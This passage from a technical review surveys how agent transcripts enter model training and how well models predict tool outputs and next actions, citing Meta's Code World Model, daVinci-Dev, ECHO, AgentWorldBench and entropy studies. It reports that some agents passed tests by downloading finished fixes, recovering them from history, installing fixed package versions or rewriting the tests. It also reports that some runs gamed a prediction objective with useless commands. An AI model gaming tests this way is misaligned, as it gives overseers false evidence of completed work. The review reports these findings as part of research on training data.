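Developers begin with code repositories that have working tests, because the tests later show whether the agent succeeded. They then need a container in which the code runs. Meta built over 35,000 of these containers in two ways. In one, an agent read a project's documentation, installed its dependencies and tried to get its tests to pass. In the other, Meta reused the automated build instructions that many projects keep on GitHub. These tend to be more accurate than documentation, since a project's builds fail as soon as its instructions are wrong.

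The next step is to find or create a task. For 55% of its transcripts, Meta took the code from just before a real bug fix and gave the agent the original bug report. For the other 45%, it introduced a bug automatically. In the date parser from the first section, for instance, a program could swap the month and day variables throughout a function. Meta kept such a change only if it made the tests fail. These bugs take little effort to produce in large numbers, but they may be easier to find than the ones programmers make.

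*No Second Run* starts from pull requests, which are code changes that programmers proposed on GitHub. Agents turned 220,000 of 260,000 pull requests into tasks with a container, instructions and tests. These three parts have to agree, which is hard to achieve. For example, if a test calls a function by a particular name but the instructions only describe what the function should do, an agent that solves the problem under another name would fail.

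A language model then attempts each task. For 801-30B-A3B, the developers ran the tasks under nine harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and SWE-agent, and obtained about 2 million transcripts. A model trained on transcripts from only one harness may learn that program's way of formatting commands and replies instead of something more general.

The models that write these transcripts have already been post-trained. Meta used Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B, and the developers of 801-30B-A3B used small and medium-sized open models such as GPT-OSS. A base model trained on the transcripts learns to imitate the actions of post-trained agents, even though it has had no post-training itself. If its predictions for the next action look sensible, that is partly because it learned from those agents.

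Developers disagree most about filtering. *No Second Run* kept 1.1 million of its 2 million transcripts after checking whether the agent had really solved the task. Some agents could pass the tests without doing the work by downloading the finished fix from GitHub, recovering it from the repository's history, installing a later version of the package without the bug, or rewriting the tests.

Meta, by contrast, kept failed attempts because it wanted the model to learn how environments respond to all kinds of actions. It removed only transcripts whose actions were too similar to those in another transcript from the same repository. Three-quarters of the transcripts from daVinci-Dev's real runs end with failing tests, but the developers repeated the successful ones three times during training. The open recipe removed about 1% of its transcripts, mostly unfinished runs.

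Keeping failed runs makes sense for teaching a model to predict tool outputs, since even a wrong command gets a real reply. It is riskier for teaching the model which action to take next, because training on failed runs with the ordinary loss makes the model more likely to repeat the same mistakes, unless something in the text marks the run as a failure.

### Transcripts without execution

Building containers is slow, and many old projects no longer run. Some developers have therefore asked a language model to write transcripts, or have rearranged existing material into transcript form.

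In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen3 model simulate how an agent could have written each of about 300,000 GitHub repositories. In the simulation, a main agent plans the project and hands each file to a sub-agent, which reads related files and then writes its own. The model wrote both the agents' actions and the replies to them. Zeng and colleagues then corrected the parts they could check, replacing the reply to each file read with the file's true contents and the code in each write with the real code. They also sampled alternative versions of the agents' reasoning and kept a new version only if it made the real code more probable. The resulting transcripts total 4 billion tokens.

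These agents never run a program, so their transcripts have no real test failures or error traces. One example includes the invented reply "Successfully wrote 89 bytes to main.py". Zeng and colleagues masked all observations from the loss so that the model would learn how reasoning leads to action instead of memorising feedback. The mask also stops the model from learning to predict invented replies, but it excludes the real contents of files that the agents read as well.

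Training on reconstructed transcripts gave a modest benefit over training on raw code. Zeng and colleagues continued training Llama3-8B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, on 20 billion tokens, 12% of which were either reconstructed transcripts or the original repositories, depending on the version. On Ruler, a test of finding information in long texts, transcripts with improved reasoning led to a score of 61.8 at a length of 65,536 tokens, compared with 61.0 for plain repositories and 58.1 for transcripts without the improved reasoning. These scores don't measure whether the model can predict a tool's reply.

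The 68.6 billion tokens of rebuilt transcripts in daVinci-Dev contain more real material. Each transcript starts with a pull request and its bug report, if there is one, then shows the relevant files and the programmer's edits in order. daVinci-Dev identified the relevant files from the finished change, so the transcript always goes straight to them, whereas an agent may have to search hundreds of files for the date parser.

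The rebuilt transcripts still helped. After fine-tuning on a small public set of transcripts, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 46.4% of SWE-bench Verified with this mid-training and 38.0% without it. With a stronger fine-tuning set, the gap was smaller, with scores of 58.2% and 56.6%. Adding the real runs to mid-training raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 58.2% to 58.5% and the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 54.1% to 56.1%.

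Real runs seem to matter more when there is no fine-tuning. The developers report that their models could work as agents straight after mid-training only if the mixture included real runs. The large model solved 47.1% of tasks with real runs alone and 54.8% when rebuilt transcripts of Python projects were added. It apparently learned a good deal about changing code from the rebuilt transcripts, and how to exchange commands and replies with a computer from the real ones.

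AgentFounder falls between the two approaches. Su and colleagues generated much of their data without calling any tools, to avoid paying for hundreds of thousands of web searches. Some examples stop at the agent's first tool call and contain no reply from the tool. Others are real transcripts to which a model has added several alternative actions at each step, followed by a statement of which option the agent chose and the tool's real reply. The model being trained can learn from those replies, but the surrounding text looks different from anything it would see while working.

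### What AgentFounder's lower loss shows

Su and colleagues also measured how agent data in pretraining affects later fine-tuning. They ran 1,340 steps of supervised fine-tuning on several versions of the model, using the same conversations and transcripts. The final training loss was 0.8656 for the version without agentic pretraining and 0.7953 for the version with 315 billion tokens of it. If these losses are in nats per token, as is usual, the first version gave the correct token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 0.42, and the second gave it 0.45.

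Both figures were measured at the end of fine-tuning. They show that the model with more agent data fitted new transcripts better after the same amount of fine-tuning, but not how well either base model predicted transcripts beforehand. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity, because the pretraining mixture included transcripts that Alibaba had discarded from earlier rounds of post-training, and these probably used similar tools and formats. Some of it could also come from the extra training itself, since Su and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained on another 315 billion tokens of ordinary text.

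The comparison is even less informative about tool outputs, because Su and colleagues report one average over all the tokens in the loss, without separating actions from observations. If they masked observations during fine-tuning, as most developers do, the figures do not include tool outputs.

The agentic training improved task performance as well as the loss. Across several benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in three attempts rose from 54.2% to 62.2%. Almost half of that gain came from the first 15 billion tokens. Even a modest amount of agent data can therefore change a base model noticeably, so small undisclosed additions could still matter.

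### Public collections and agent logs on the web

Smaller developers can use transcripts that others have published. AgentTrove, one of the larger public collections, has about 1.7 million rows. If each row is one transcript, that is more than the 1.1 million software transcripts used to train 801-30B-A3B, though the row count doesn't show how long the transcripts are. The public set that daVinci-Dev's developers used for their weaker fine-tuning is much smaller, at 0.11 billion tokens, and most of its transcripts come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

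Transcripts can also enter pretraining by accident, when people post agent logs in bug reports, repositories and blog posts that a web crawler later collects. Nobody seems to have published a count of these logs. Their number has presumably grown with the use of coding agents, so a corpus from a 2026 crawl should contain more of them than FineWeb or DCLM. The filters that remove installation logs would probably remove many bare transcripts too.

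Excluding bots filters out only some agent-written work. For example, daVinci-Dev excluded pull requests from bots, but agents often work through a programmer's own account, and the account name then doesn't show that an agent was involved.

A crawl of the public web would also miss transcripts that developers collect privately. Peng and colleagues used transcripts of real software development and office work. They replaced names and other sensitive details with consistent substitutes, removed formatting added by the harness, and tidied the tool outputs. Tidying makes the text easier to learn from, but a model trained on it will have seen cleaner outputs than it gets in use.

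### What "base model" now means

A model mid-trained on millions of transcripts still counts as a base model, but it differs greatly from the base models of a few years ago. The larger daVinci-Dev model fixes over half of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified before any fine-tuning.

Developers name training stages loosely, which makes it hard to recognise models that were trained on agent transcripts before post-training. Meta used the name "cwm-pretrain" for the version of Code World Model it released from the end of mid-training, although that version had already been trained on the 3 million transcripts. SII and Xinxu AI count their transcript stage as part of pretraining, so describing 801-30B-A3B-Base as only pretrained would not rule out training on transcripts.

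Anyone who claims that "base models" predict tool outputs well, or predict the next action with high confidence, should therefore name the model, describe its training data, and state whether observations were included in the loss. If two models were trained on the same transcripts but only one had observations in its loss, only that one would have been trained directly to predict tool outputs. Predictions of the next action depend on which agents wrote the transcripts and whether the developers kept the failures.

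Most laboratories do not publish enough to answer these questions. Su and colleagues note that GLM-4.5, an open model from another Chinese developer, had synthetic agent transcripts in its mid-training, but they do not say how many. Developers of closed models disclose even less. Outsiders can test how well a model predicts transcripts, but they cannot tell whether it learned to do so from ordinary text or from millions of similar examples.

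The best available evidence would come from testing the same model before and after developers add transcripts. This is possible for AgentFounder and daVinci-Dev, which both started from public Qwen base models, if the later checkpoints are also public. The test would measure only the effect of the added data, since the Qwen models may already have been trained on some transcripts. For Code World Model, Meta released checkpoints from after mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the one from before it added the transcripts.

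## How well do models predict what a tool will return?

Models predict most tokens of terminal output well, but they often get a tool's whole reply wrong. In the most direct test so far, small open models typically gave the next token of real terminal output a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. When models write the whole reply, results range from almost perfect in simple simulated worlds to poor for web searches. Nearly all of these tests used post-trained models, so there is little direct evidence about base models.

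### Loss on real terminal output

Shrivastava and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran the most direct test as part of their work on ECHO, a training method for terminal agents. Qwen3-32B attempted each of 271 tasks eight times, producing 2,168 transcripts. The researchers then ran smaller models on these transcripts and recorded the probability each model gave to every token the terminal had printed. Because Qwen3-32B had issued the commands, the smaller models couldn't score well just by being familiar with the results of their own commands.

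The tasks came from three sets. One has 100 tasks held out from ECHO's training collection, and another has 71 tasks in data processing, system operations and software development. The third, TBLite, has 100 tasks in the style of the Terminal-Bench benchmark, at a difficulty suited to small models.

| Task set | Model | Loss before training (nats per token) | Perplexity | Loss after ECHO | Perplexity |
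|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 1.34 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Held-out tasks | Qwen3-14B | 0.24 | 1.27 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Development tasks | Qwen3-8B | 0.46 | 1.58 | 0.32 | 1.38 |
| Development tasks | Qwen3-14B | 0.39 | 1.48 | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| TBLite | Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| TBLite | Qwen3-14B | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.23 | 1.26 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which equals the number of equally likely options that would produce the same loss. A perplexity of 1.42 therefore means less uncertainty than a coin toss. The scaling formula in the first section gave a loss of 1.86 nats for ordinary text, or a perplexity of 6.4. Terminal output seems much easier to predict, even allowing for the different tokenizers.

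Much of that ease probably comes from text that is already in the transcript. If an agent writes a script and then prints it, the terminal returns text the model has just read. Error traces quote lines of code, and file listings repeat names and paths. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team on models that simulate tools, describes many tool replies as little more than copies of the request. It classes a reply as an echo if the reply contains at least 70% of the words in the agent's action and fewer than 30% of the reply's words are new. In training, only 5% of the tokens in these replies count towards the loss.

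A low average loss can therefore hide tokens that the model predicts badly. Qwen3-8B's average loss on TBLite is 0.35 nats. If 80% of the tokens were near-copies with a loss of 0.02 each, the other 20% would average 1.67 nats, a typical probability of 0.19. If 90% were near-copies, the other 10% would average 3.3 nats, a typical probability of 0.04. Shrivastava and colleagues give one average for each task set, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth.

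These figures also don't describe base models. Like Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B had almost certainly been post-trained, since it too writes a block of reasoning before each command. Post-training could improve or worsen this kind of prediction, so Qwen3-8B-Base might do better or worse than 0.35 on the same transcripts. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on actions alone made a model worse at predicting tool outputs than its starting checkpoint.

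### ECHO

ECHO adds a second term to the usual reinforcement-learning loss:

L = L_GRPO + λ · L_env, where L_env = −(1/|O|) · Σ log q(x_t | x_<t)

The GRPO term covers the action tokens. The sum in L_env covers only tokens of actual terminal output, not the harness's stock warnings, while |O| counts all observation tokens. The constant λ weights prediction relative to task success. ECHO needs no extra attempts or passes through the model, because GRPO already computes probabilities for the whole transcript.

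The method lets a model learn from failed attempts, because they still contain real terminal output. With Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeed, and when all 16 attempts at a task fail, GRPO provides no training signal because all the rewards are the same.

ECHO clearly lowered the loss on terminal output on every task set, which GRPO alone did not do. The largest drop, from 0.29 to 0.07 for the 8B model, was on tasks similar to those in training. The loss fell by between a fifth and a third on the other two sets, so part of what the models learned carried over to less familiar tasks.

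ECHO also improved the agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, Qwen3-8B solved 5.17% on a single attempt with ECHO and 2.70% with GRPO alone. Qwen3-14B solved 10.79% with ECHO and 5.17% with GRPO alone. Shrivastava and colleagues put the standard error of each score at about 1.5 percentage points, so the 8B model's gain could easily be chance. The 14B model's gain is more convincing, and so is the 8B model's rise from 54.9% to 63.7% on the held-out tasks.

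The weight λ has to stay small. Values between 0.01 and 0.05 worked well, and most runs used 0.05. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into attempts whose terminal output was easy to predict but useless for the task. This can happen because the agent chooses its own commands, so it can lower its prediction loss by choosing commands with predictable output.

The researchers also removed the reward and trained their best 8B model for 100 more steps on prediction alone. Its success rate rose by at most 10.0 points on a set of Python scripting tasks and 5.2 points on the development tasks, after they discarded attempts with malformed commands. On TBLite it fell by 3.9 points. They suspect that the scripting tasks helped because an error trace or a printed value shows directly what the agent should change. TBLite tasks depend more on files and processes that the terminal doesn't show.

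### Writing the whole reply

A model with a low loss per token is still unlikely to reproduce an entire reply. At 0.35 nats per token, a 20-token reply has a total loss of 7 nats, so a model sampling from its own distribution would produce that exact reply about once in 1,100 tries. When a test has models write the reply, the results depend heavily on the rule for what counts as correct.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, used exact matching. They asked models to predict the next reply in five text environments:

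- ALFWorld, a simulated household
- SciWorld, a set of simulated science experiments
- TextWorld, a text adventure game
- WebShop, an online store
- StableToolBench, a collection of responses from web APIs

The commercial models were given either no examples or three. The researchers also fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 40,000 to 70,000 transcripts from each of the first four environments and 160,000 single exchanges from StableToolBench. The table gives the share of replies that were exactly right. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the prompted model because it was the most accurate in most tests.

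| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

The fine-tuned models did best in ALFWorld and SciWorld, the two environments where Li and colleagues gave the model a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The five environments also differ in other ways. In TextWorld, for instance, several wordings can describe the same result, so exact matching can mark a correct prediction wrong.

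Errors can build up when a model simulates the environment for a whole task. Li and colleagues measured this by having agents work inside the fine-tuned Qwen model's simulation, then replaying their actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as actions the agents chose in the real environment. In WebShop, where about one in five of the model's predictions was wrong, they succeeded 67% as often.

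Recognising the right tool output is easier for models than writing it. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) showed three models a screen and an action, then asked which of two screens came next. The wrong option was the most similar screen from the same transcript. The models chose correctly 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Seven kinds of environment

The Qwen team trained two models on more than 10 million transcripts to simulate environments. It also built a test called AgentWorldBench from 2,170 replies given by real environments in seven domains. A model reads the transcript up to each reply and predicts what the reply will be. GPT-5.2 compares the prediction with the real reply and rates the prediction's format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The average rating is rescaled to 0–100, so it is not a percentage of correct predictions.

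| Model | Tool servers (MCP) | Web search | Terminal | Software work | Average of all seven domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 68.3 | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B-A17B | 68.2 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. The best scores in the three domains not shown were 61.7 for Android phones, 54.7 for web browsers and 70.2 for desktop computers. Web search was by far the hardest domain for every model. All three judge models that the team compared rated factual accuracy the weakest of the five qualities.

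Special training raised the larger model's average by 4.0 points and a 35-billion-parameter model's by 8.7, less than one might expect from the amount of data. Part of the benefit may come from how the models present their predictions. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on terminal data alone raised a smaller model's web search score by 11.8 points. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes such gains to general knowledge of how environments respond. But practice with terminals cannot teach a model what a search engine will return, and the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may mostly have learned what kind of prediction the judge scores highly.

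### Fixed formats

These results make more sense when we separate the kinds of text in a reply, as we did with the test summary in the first section.

Models learn fixed formats quickly. Early in ECHO's training, for example, models memorised stock warnings, and their loss on that text fell from about 5.6 nats per token to under 0.05. A few examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. With three examples, GPT-5's accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests rose from 13% to 49% in SciWorld and from 9% to 44% in TextWorld. The examples contained little information about the test tasks, so most of the improvement was probably in how the model worded its replies.

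Deshpande (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, tested simulated API calls. Giving an open model three examples raised the overlap between its simulated responses and the real ones from 0.29 to 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1. The examples made no difference on another set of tools, where the overlap was already 0.74 without them.

An agent transcript supplies such examples as it grows. After two or three commands, the context includes the shell prompt, the way the harness wraps each reply and the usual layout of the test summary. The model's predictions of format should therefore improve during a run, even if the harness was absent from its training data. A test that scores only the first reply would underestimate how well the model predicts format.

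### Results that follow from the context

Sometimes the transcript contains everything needed to work out what a tool will return. For example, if the agent has opened a short script and its input, a careful reader could compute what the script will print.

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, tested models on 400 cases from 371 programs, mainly solutions to programming contests. Each model saw the source code and an input but could not run any code. It predicted the final output for one input that produces a short run and another that produces a longer one. It also predicted the values of selected variables partway through a loop and just after the loop ended.

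| Model and setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

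Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between columns have several causes. A longer run often produces larger numbers and takes different branches, and the questions about variables require an answer in JSON. But reasoning has a large effect in every column, and models that can work out a program's output step by step often cannot give it immediately.

A measurement of loss like the one by Shrivastava and colleagues records the probability a base model assigns to the terminal's reply directly after the command, so the model can't reason about the reply first. The agent's own reasoning may help somewhat if it is in the transcript and includes a guess about the result. Otherwise, the measurement is closer to the rows with little or no reasoning, and it will understate how well the same model could predict the reply if it reasoned first.

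Training on records of program execution can improve a model's predictions of what code will return. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Meta added line-by-line records of running Python programs to the mid-training of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy on CRUXEval, a test of predicting the output of Python functions 3 to 13 lines long, rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. But the records didn't make it better at fixing bugs. After supervised fine-tuning, it solved 18.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.6% for the version trained without them.

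Familiarity with ordinary programs can also mislead a model. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) gave open coding models the formal rules of a small programming language and asked whether a program would run or stop with an error. Some versions changed the rules so that, for example, a plus sign meant subtraction. The models did especially badly on these versions and tended to follow the usual meanings instead of the rules they were given. An agent could face a milder version of this problem on a system where someone has redefined a common command.

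### Predicting the output of machine-learning experiments

Longer programs often produce some results that follow from the code and some that don't. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to predict the terminal output of machine-learning scripts. The training data had 497,056 programs that agents had written and run for 17 data-science tasks. Over half had crashed. The model predicts the output from the code, the installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit.

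A judge model found that the small model's predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs for the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model that could reason at length but had no training on these tasks, scored 41.1%. Copying the output of the most similar training program scored 28.0%, so the small model had learned more than which programs are similar.

Its accuracy depended on how much of the answer was visible in the code:

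| Result of the real run | MLE-World's output matched | DeepSeek-V4-Flash's output matched |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an undefined name | 96.2% | 84.9% |
| Syntax error | 90.1% | 34.8% |
| Finished without an error | 86.8% | 35.6% |
| Invalid value | 67.2% | 41.4% |
| Index out of range | 41.0% | 35.9% |
| Ran out of time or interrupted | 46.1% | 1.6% |

An undefined name or a syntax error is visible in the script. Whether an index is out of range usually depends on a list's length, which may come from the data, but only 26 cases involved this error. Predicting a timeout requires estimating how fast the script will run on a particular machine. Ko and colleagues give the same explanation for their model's errors, which didn't simply follow how common each result was in training.

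Much of the model's advantage came from having trained on the same tasks. On three tasks left out of its training, its output matched in 53.3% of cases, against 42.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so its lead shrank from 37 percentage points to 11. Earlier results for a task help predict the score a script will report, for example. On the original 17 tasks, guessing the median score of earlier programs for the task came within 5% of the real score 55% of the time. The much larger DeepSeek model, which had not seen those earlier scores, came that close only 19% of the time.

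### Facts that the model has not been shown

In the first section's example, `cat test_dates.py` returns the contents of a file. The command alone does not determine those contents, so if the agent has not opened the file before, the model can only generate a plausible test file.

The system for training software agents in *SWE-World* (2026) is designed around this problem. A language model simulates the results of running code, but a real file system handles reading and editing files. The paper warns that a model simulating file operations may invent files or their contents and badly mislead the agent. File operations also take little compute, so there is little reason to simulate them.

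Other facts don't appear in any earlier output but can still be inferred from the transcript. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that deletes a file called `report.txt`, after which the terminal prints nothing useful. Many turns later, the agent tries to read the file and gets an error. The transcript includes the command that deleted the file, so a model that keeps track of the agent's actions can predict the error. A model that doesn't predict it has a problem with memory or attention, which more training may correct. Their remedy is a simulator that keeps a separate record of the environment's state and updates it after each action. It predicted replies better than ordinary prompting in all the environments where they tested single replies.

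Web search scores so low on AgentWorldBench mainly because the results depend on information outside the transcript. A search engine returns pages that may have changed since the model's training, and the model can infer little about them from the query. The Qwen team also found that its simulated environments were less useful for training agents when the simulator had no detailed description of the starting state, such as a terminal's installed packages and the files in each folder.

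The source files of popular open-source projects are probably in most models' pretraining data, so a model may be able to reproduce part of a file that the agent has not yet opened. Predictions could therefore be more accurate on public benchmarks, which mostly use well-known projects, than on a company's private code.

### Noise

AgentWorldBench allows for noise such as process numbers, timestamps and memory addresses. The judge requires an exact match for content that the transcript determines, such as the output of `echo`. For timestamps and process numbers, it checks only that the format is right and the value is possible. It is similarly lenient about facts that existed before the run but were never shown, such as the exact version of a compiler.

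Loss, by contrast, counts every token. It penalises a model for each digit of a process number it fails to predict and gives full credit for each file path it copies, so the two kinds of test can rank the same models differently. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) criticises next-token training on similar grounds, for rewarding the exact wording of a reply over its meaning. It proposes rewarding a prediction if a separate model places it close enough in meaning to the real reply. This tolerates harmless differences in wording, but it might also miss the difference between "3 passed" and "4 passed".

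Shrivastava and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much terminal output is noise. During training with ECHO, the loss levelled off at 0.05 to 0.10 nats per token, which they call the irreducible entropy of terminal output. Cross-entropy cannot be lower than entropy, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on that entropy, and only for the commands those agents ran on those tasks. On TBLite, the loss after training was still 0.25 for the 8B model and 0.23 for the 14B model. These losses may be close because most of what remains is noise, or because both models lack the same information about the files and processes involved.

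### Which of these results are about base models?

Only Meta's CRUXEval experiment measures a base model's predictions before any post-training, and that model's mid-training was designed to improve those predictions. CRUXEval also tests short Python functions, not the output of a shell or a web service.

| Test | Models tested | True base models? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on terminal output, Shrivastava and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | No |
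| Five text environments, prompted | Commercial GPT, Gemini and Claude models | No |
| Five text environments, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | At the start, but tested only after training on replies |
| AgentWorldBench | Fourteen existing models and two Qwen-AgentWorld models | No |
| Machine-learning scripts, Ko and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B after fine-tuning, and two prompted models | Apparently not |
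| Contest programs, Chen and colleagues | Four model families | No |
| CRUXEval, Meta's experiment | An 8-billion-parameter model after mid-training | Yes |

The Qwen team calls the models it started from "base" checkpoints, but it ran them with their reasoning mode switched on, which suggests they were post-trained.

Li and colleagues' fine-tuned models show that a base model can learn to predict a simple environment almost perfectly if the model has the relevant facts. The study gives no scores for the base models without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well they predicted the replies beforehand. A low score would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a base model may ignore the instruction to predict a reply and continue the text in some other way. In a test that requires a written answer, this looks the same as not knowing the reply.

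Measuring loss avoids that problem because it requires only the transcript and the real reply, so the model doesn't have to follow instructions. The 2,168 transcripts from Qwen3-32B would work as well for Qwen3-8B-Base as for Qwen3-8B, and comparing the two models' losses would show how much post-training had changed the predictions. To be useful, the comparison should report loss separately for copied text, computable results, unseen facts and noise.

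## How certain are models of the next action after reading tool output?

Agents are often least certain just as they begin to respond to a tool's output. Their uncertainty usually falls within a few dozen tokens, once they have settled on an action. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because tool output is unfamiliar text that makes the model's predictions less reliable, or because several next steps are reasonable at that point. The second explanation fits most of the measurements better, but base models with no agent training do sometimes break down when they use tools.

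### Entropy after a tool call

Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, measured the entropy of the tokens that agents wrote while answering knowledge questions with a search engine or solving calculation problems with a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, to a higher level than in the agent's early reasoning. Search results raised it more than Python output did. They discuss the entropy curves without naming the model or giving an average increase, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with later results.

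Dong and colleagues built a reinforcement-learning method, ARPO, on this finding. After each tool output, the model writes a few tokens, and ARPO compares their entropy with that of the first tokens in the attempt. If entropy has risen enough, ARPO starts extra attempts from that point, on the idea that high uncertainty marks a decision worth exploring. In their tests, ARPO produced better agents than methods that sample only whole attempts, with half as many tool calls during training.

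Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, ran Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B over agents' transcripts of competition mathematics problems (MATH) and found that entropy peaks where an action begins and then declines. They also used transcripts of web searches (SimpleQA) and software repairs (SWE-Smith), and they describe a general pattern in which the next action is hard for the model to predict, but the rest of the action is easy to predict once it has begun. Alibaba uses the name Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for a base model and adds "Instruct" for the post-trained version, so the peak probably doesn't depend on post-training.

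An agent usually begins an action right after a tool's reply, so Dong's rise and Meng's peak are largely the same event. Entropy would probably rise at that point even if the tool had returned nothing, because the end of the previous action was so predictable. Dong and colleagues also compared entropy after the reply with entropy during the agent's early reasoning, which is a fairer comparison.

### Errors, progress and longer stretches of text

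Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaDiana* that entropy often falls after tool feedback. They tested Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT on difficult maths and science questions, and plotted entropy against the number of tokens since the tool's reply. Their results may well agree with ARPO's starting point, despite seeming to contradict it, because entropy can start high after the reply and then fall, as in Meng's data. Entropy fell in runs with wrong final answers as well as right ones, so growing certainty after a tool call is poor evidence that the agent will answer correctly.

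The harness also affected the results. On MMMU-Pro, a test that combines text and images, Gemma's mean entropy under the OpenClaw harness was highest in runs with one tool call and lower in runs with more. Under the OpenCode harness, entropy in runs with wrong answers peaked at around four calls.

Zhou and colleagues calculated entropy from only the most likely tokens at each position, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. This can greatly underestimate uncertainty. Suppose two tokens have a probability of 0.3 each and another thousand share the remaining 0.4 evenly. The full entropy is about 3.9 nats, but a calculation from the top two tokens gives 0.69. If unfamiliar text makes a model's predictions more random, this method could miss much of the effect.

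*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured entropy over the full vocabulary for agents carrying out tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. Within each run, it compared turns after an error message, turns after measurable progress, and ordinary turns with neither. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 starting checkpoint, entropy over the first 20 tokens was 0.235 nats higher after an error than on ordinary turns. The model's uncertainty therefore depends on the content of the tool reply, as well as on the fact that a new action is beginning.

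Over longer stretches of text, the average change is much smaller. In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the mean entropy of the reasoning before a tool call with that of all the reasoning between that call and the next. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the data used for ARPO and used a judge model to rate each tool call as good or poor. The table gives the average change in entropy, assuming natural logarithms.

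| Task | Qwen3-8B, good calls | Qwen3-8B, poor calls | Llama-3.1-8B, good calls | Llama-3.1-8B, poor calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −0.037 | +0.018 | −0.041 | −0.001 |
| Search | −0.014 | +0.038 | +0.001 | +0.033 |
| Deep search | −0.023 | +0.003 | −0.030 | +0.002 |
| Average | −0.025 | +0.019 | −0.024 | +0.011 |

Entropy fell after good calls in five of six cases and rose after poor calls in five of six. This is compatible with the jump in entropy that ARPO starts from, because entropy can rise for 50 tokens and still be lower on average over the next several hundred.

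Li and colleagues then rewarded agents for tool calls that lowered entropy, whereas ARPO makes extra attempts where entropy rises. On five reasoning benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.0% with the better version of their reward, 37.4% with ARPO and 36.4% with ordinary GRPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, ARPO did slightly worse than GRPO. Opposite uses of the same signal can apparently both help, so we can't infer what the entropy means from a training method's success.

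### SimpleTIR's account of collapse

Reinforcement learning on runs with several tool calls often becomes unstable, and Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, blame unfamiliar tool output. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, both true base models, to solve maths problems with Python. They explain the collapse as a chain of events:

1. The interpreter's output enters the context and may look unlike the text the model learned from.
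2. The model's predictions become more random, so it is more likely to sample tokens with very low probabilities.
3. Those tokens become part of the context for the next turn, which moves even further from familiar text.
4. After a few turns, the model writes nonsense.

Leaving the tool's output out of the loss doesn't prevent this, because the model still reads it before writing.

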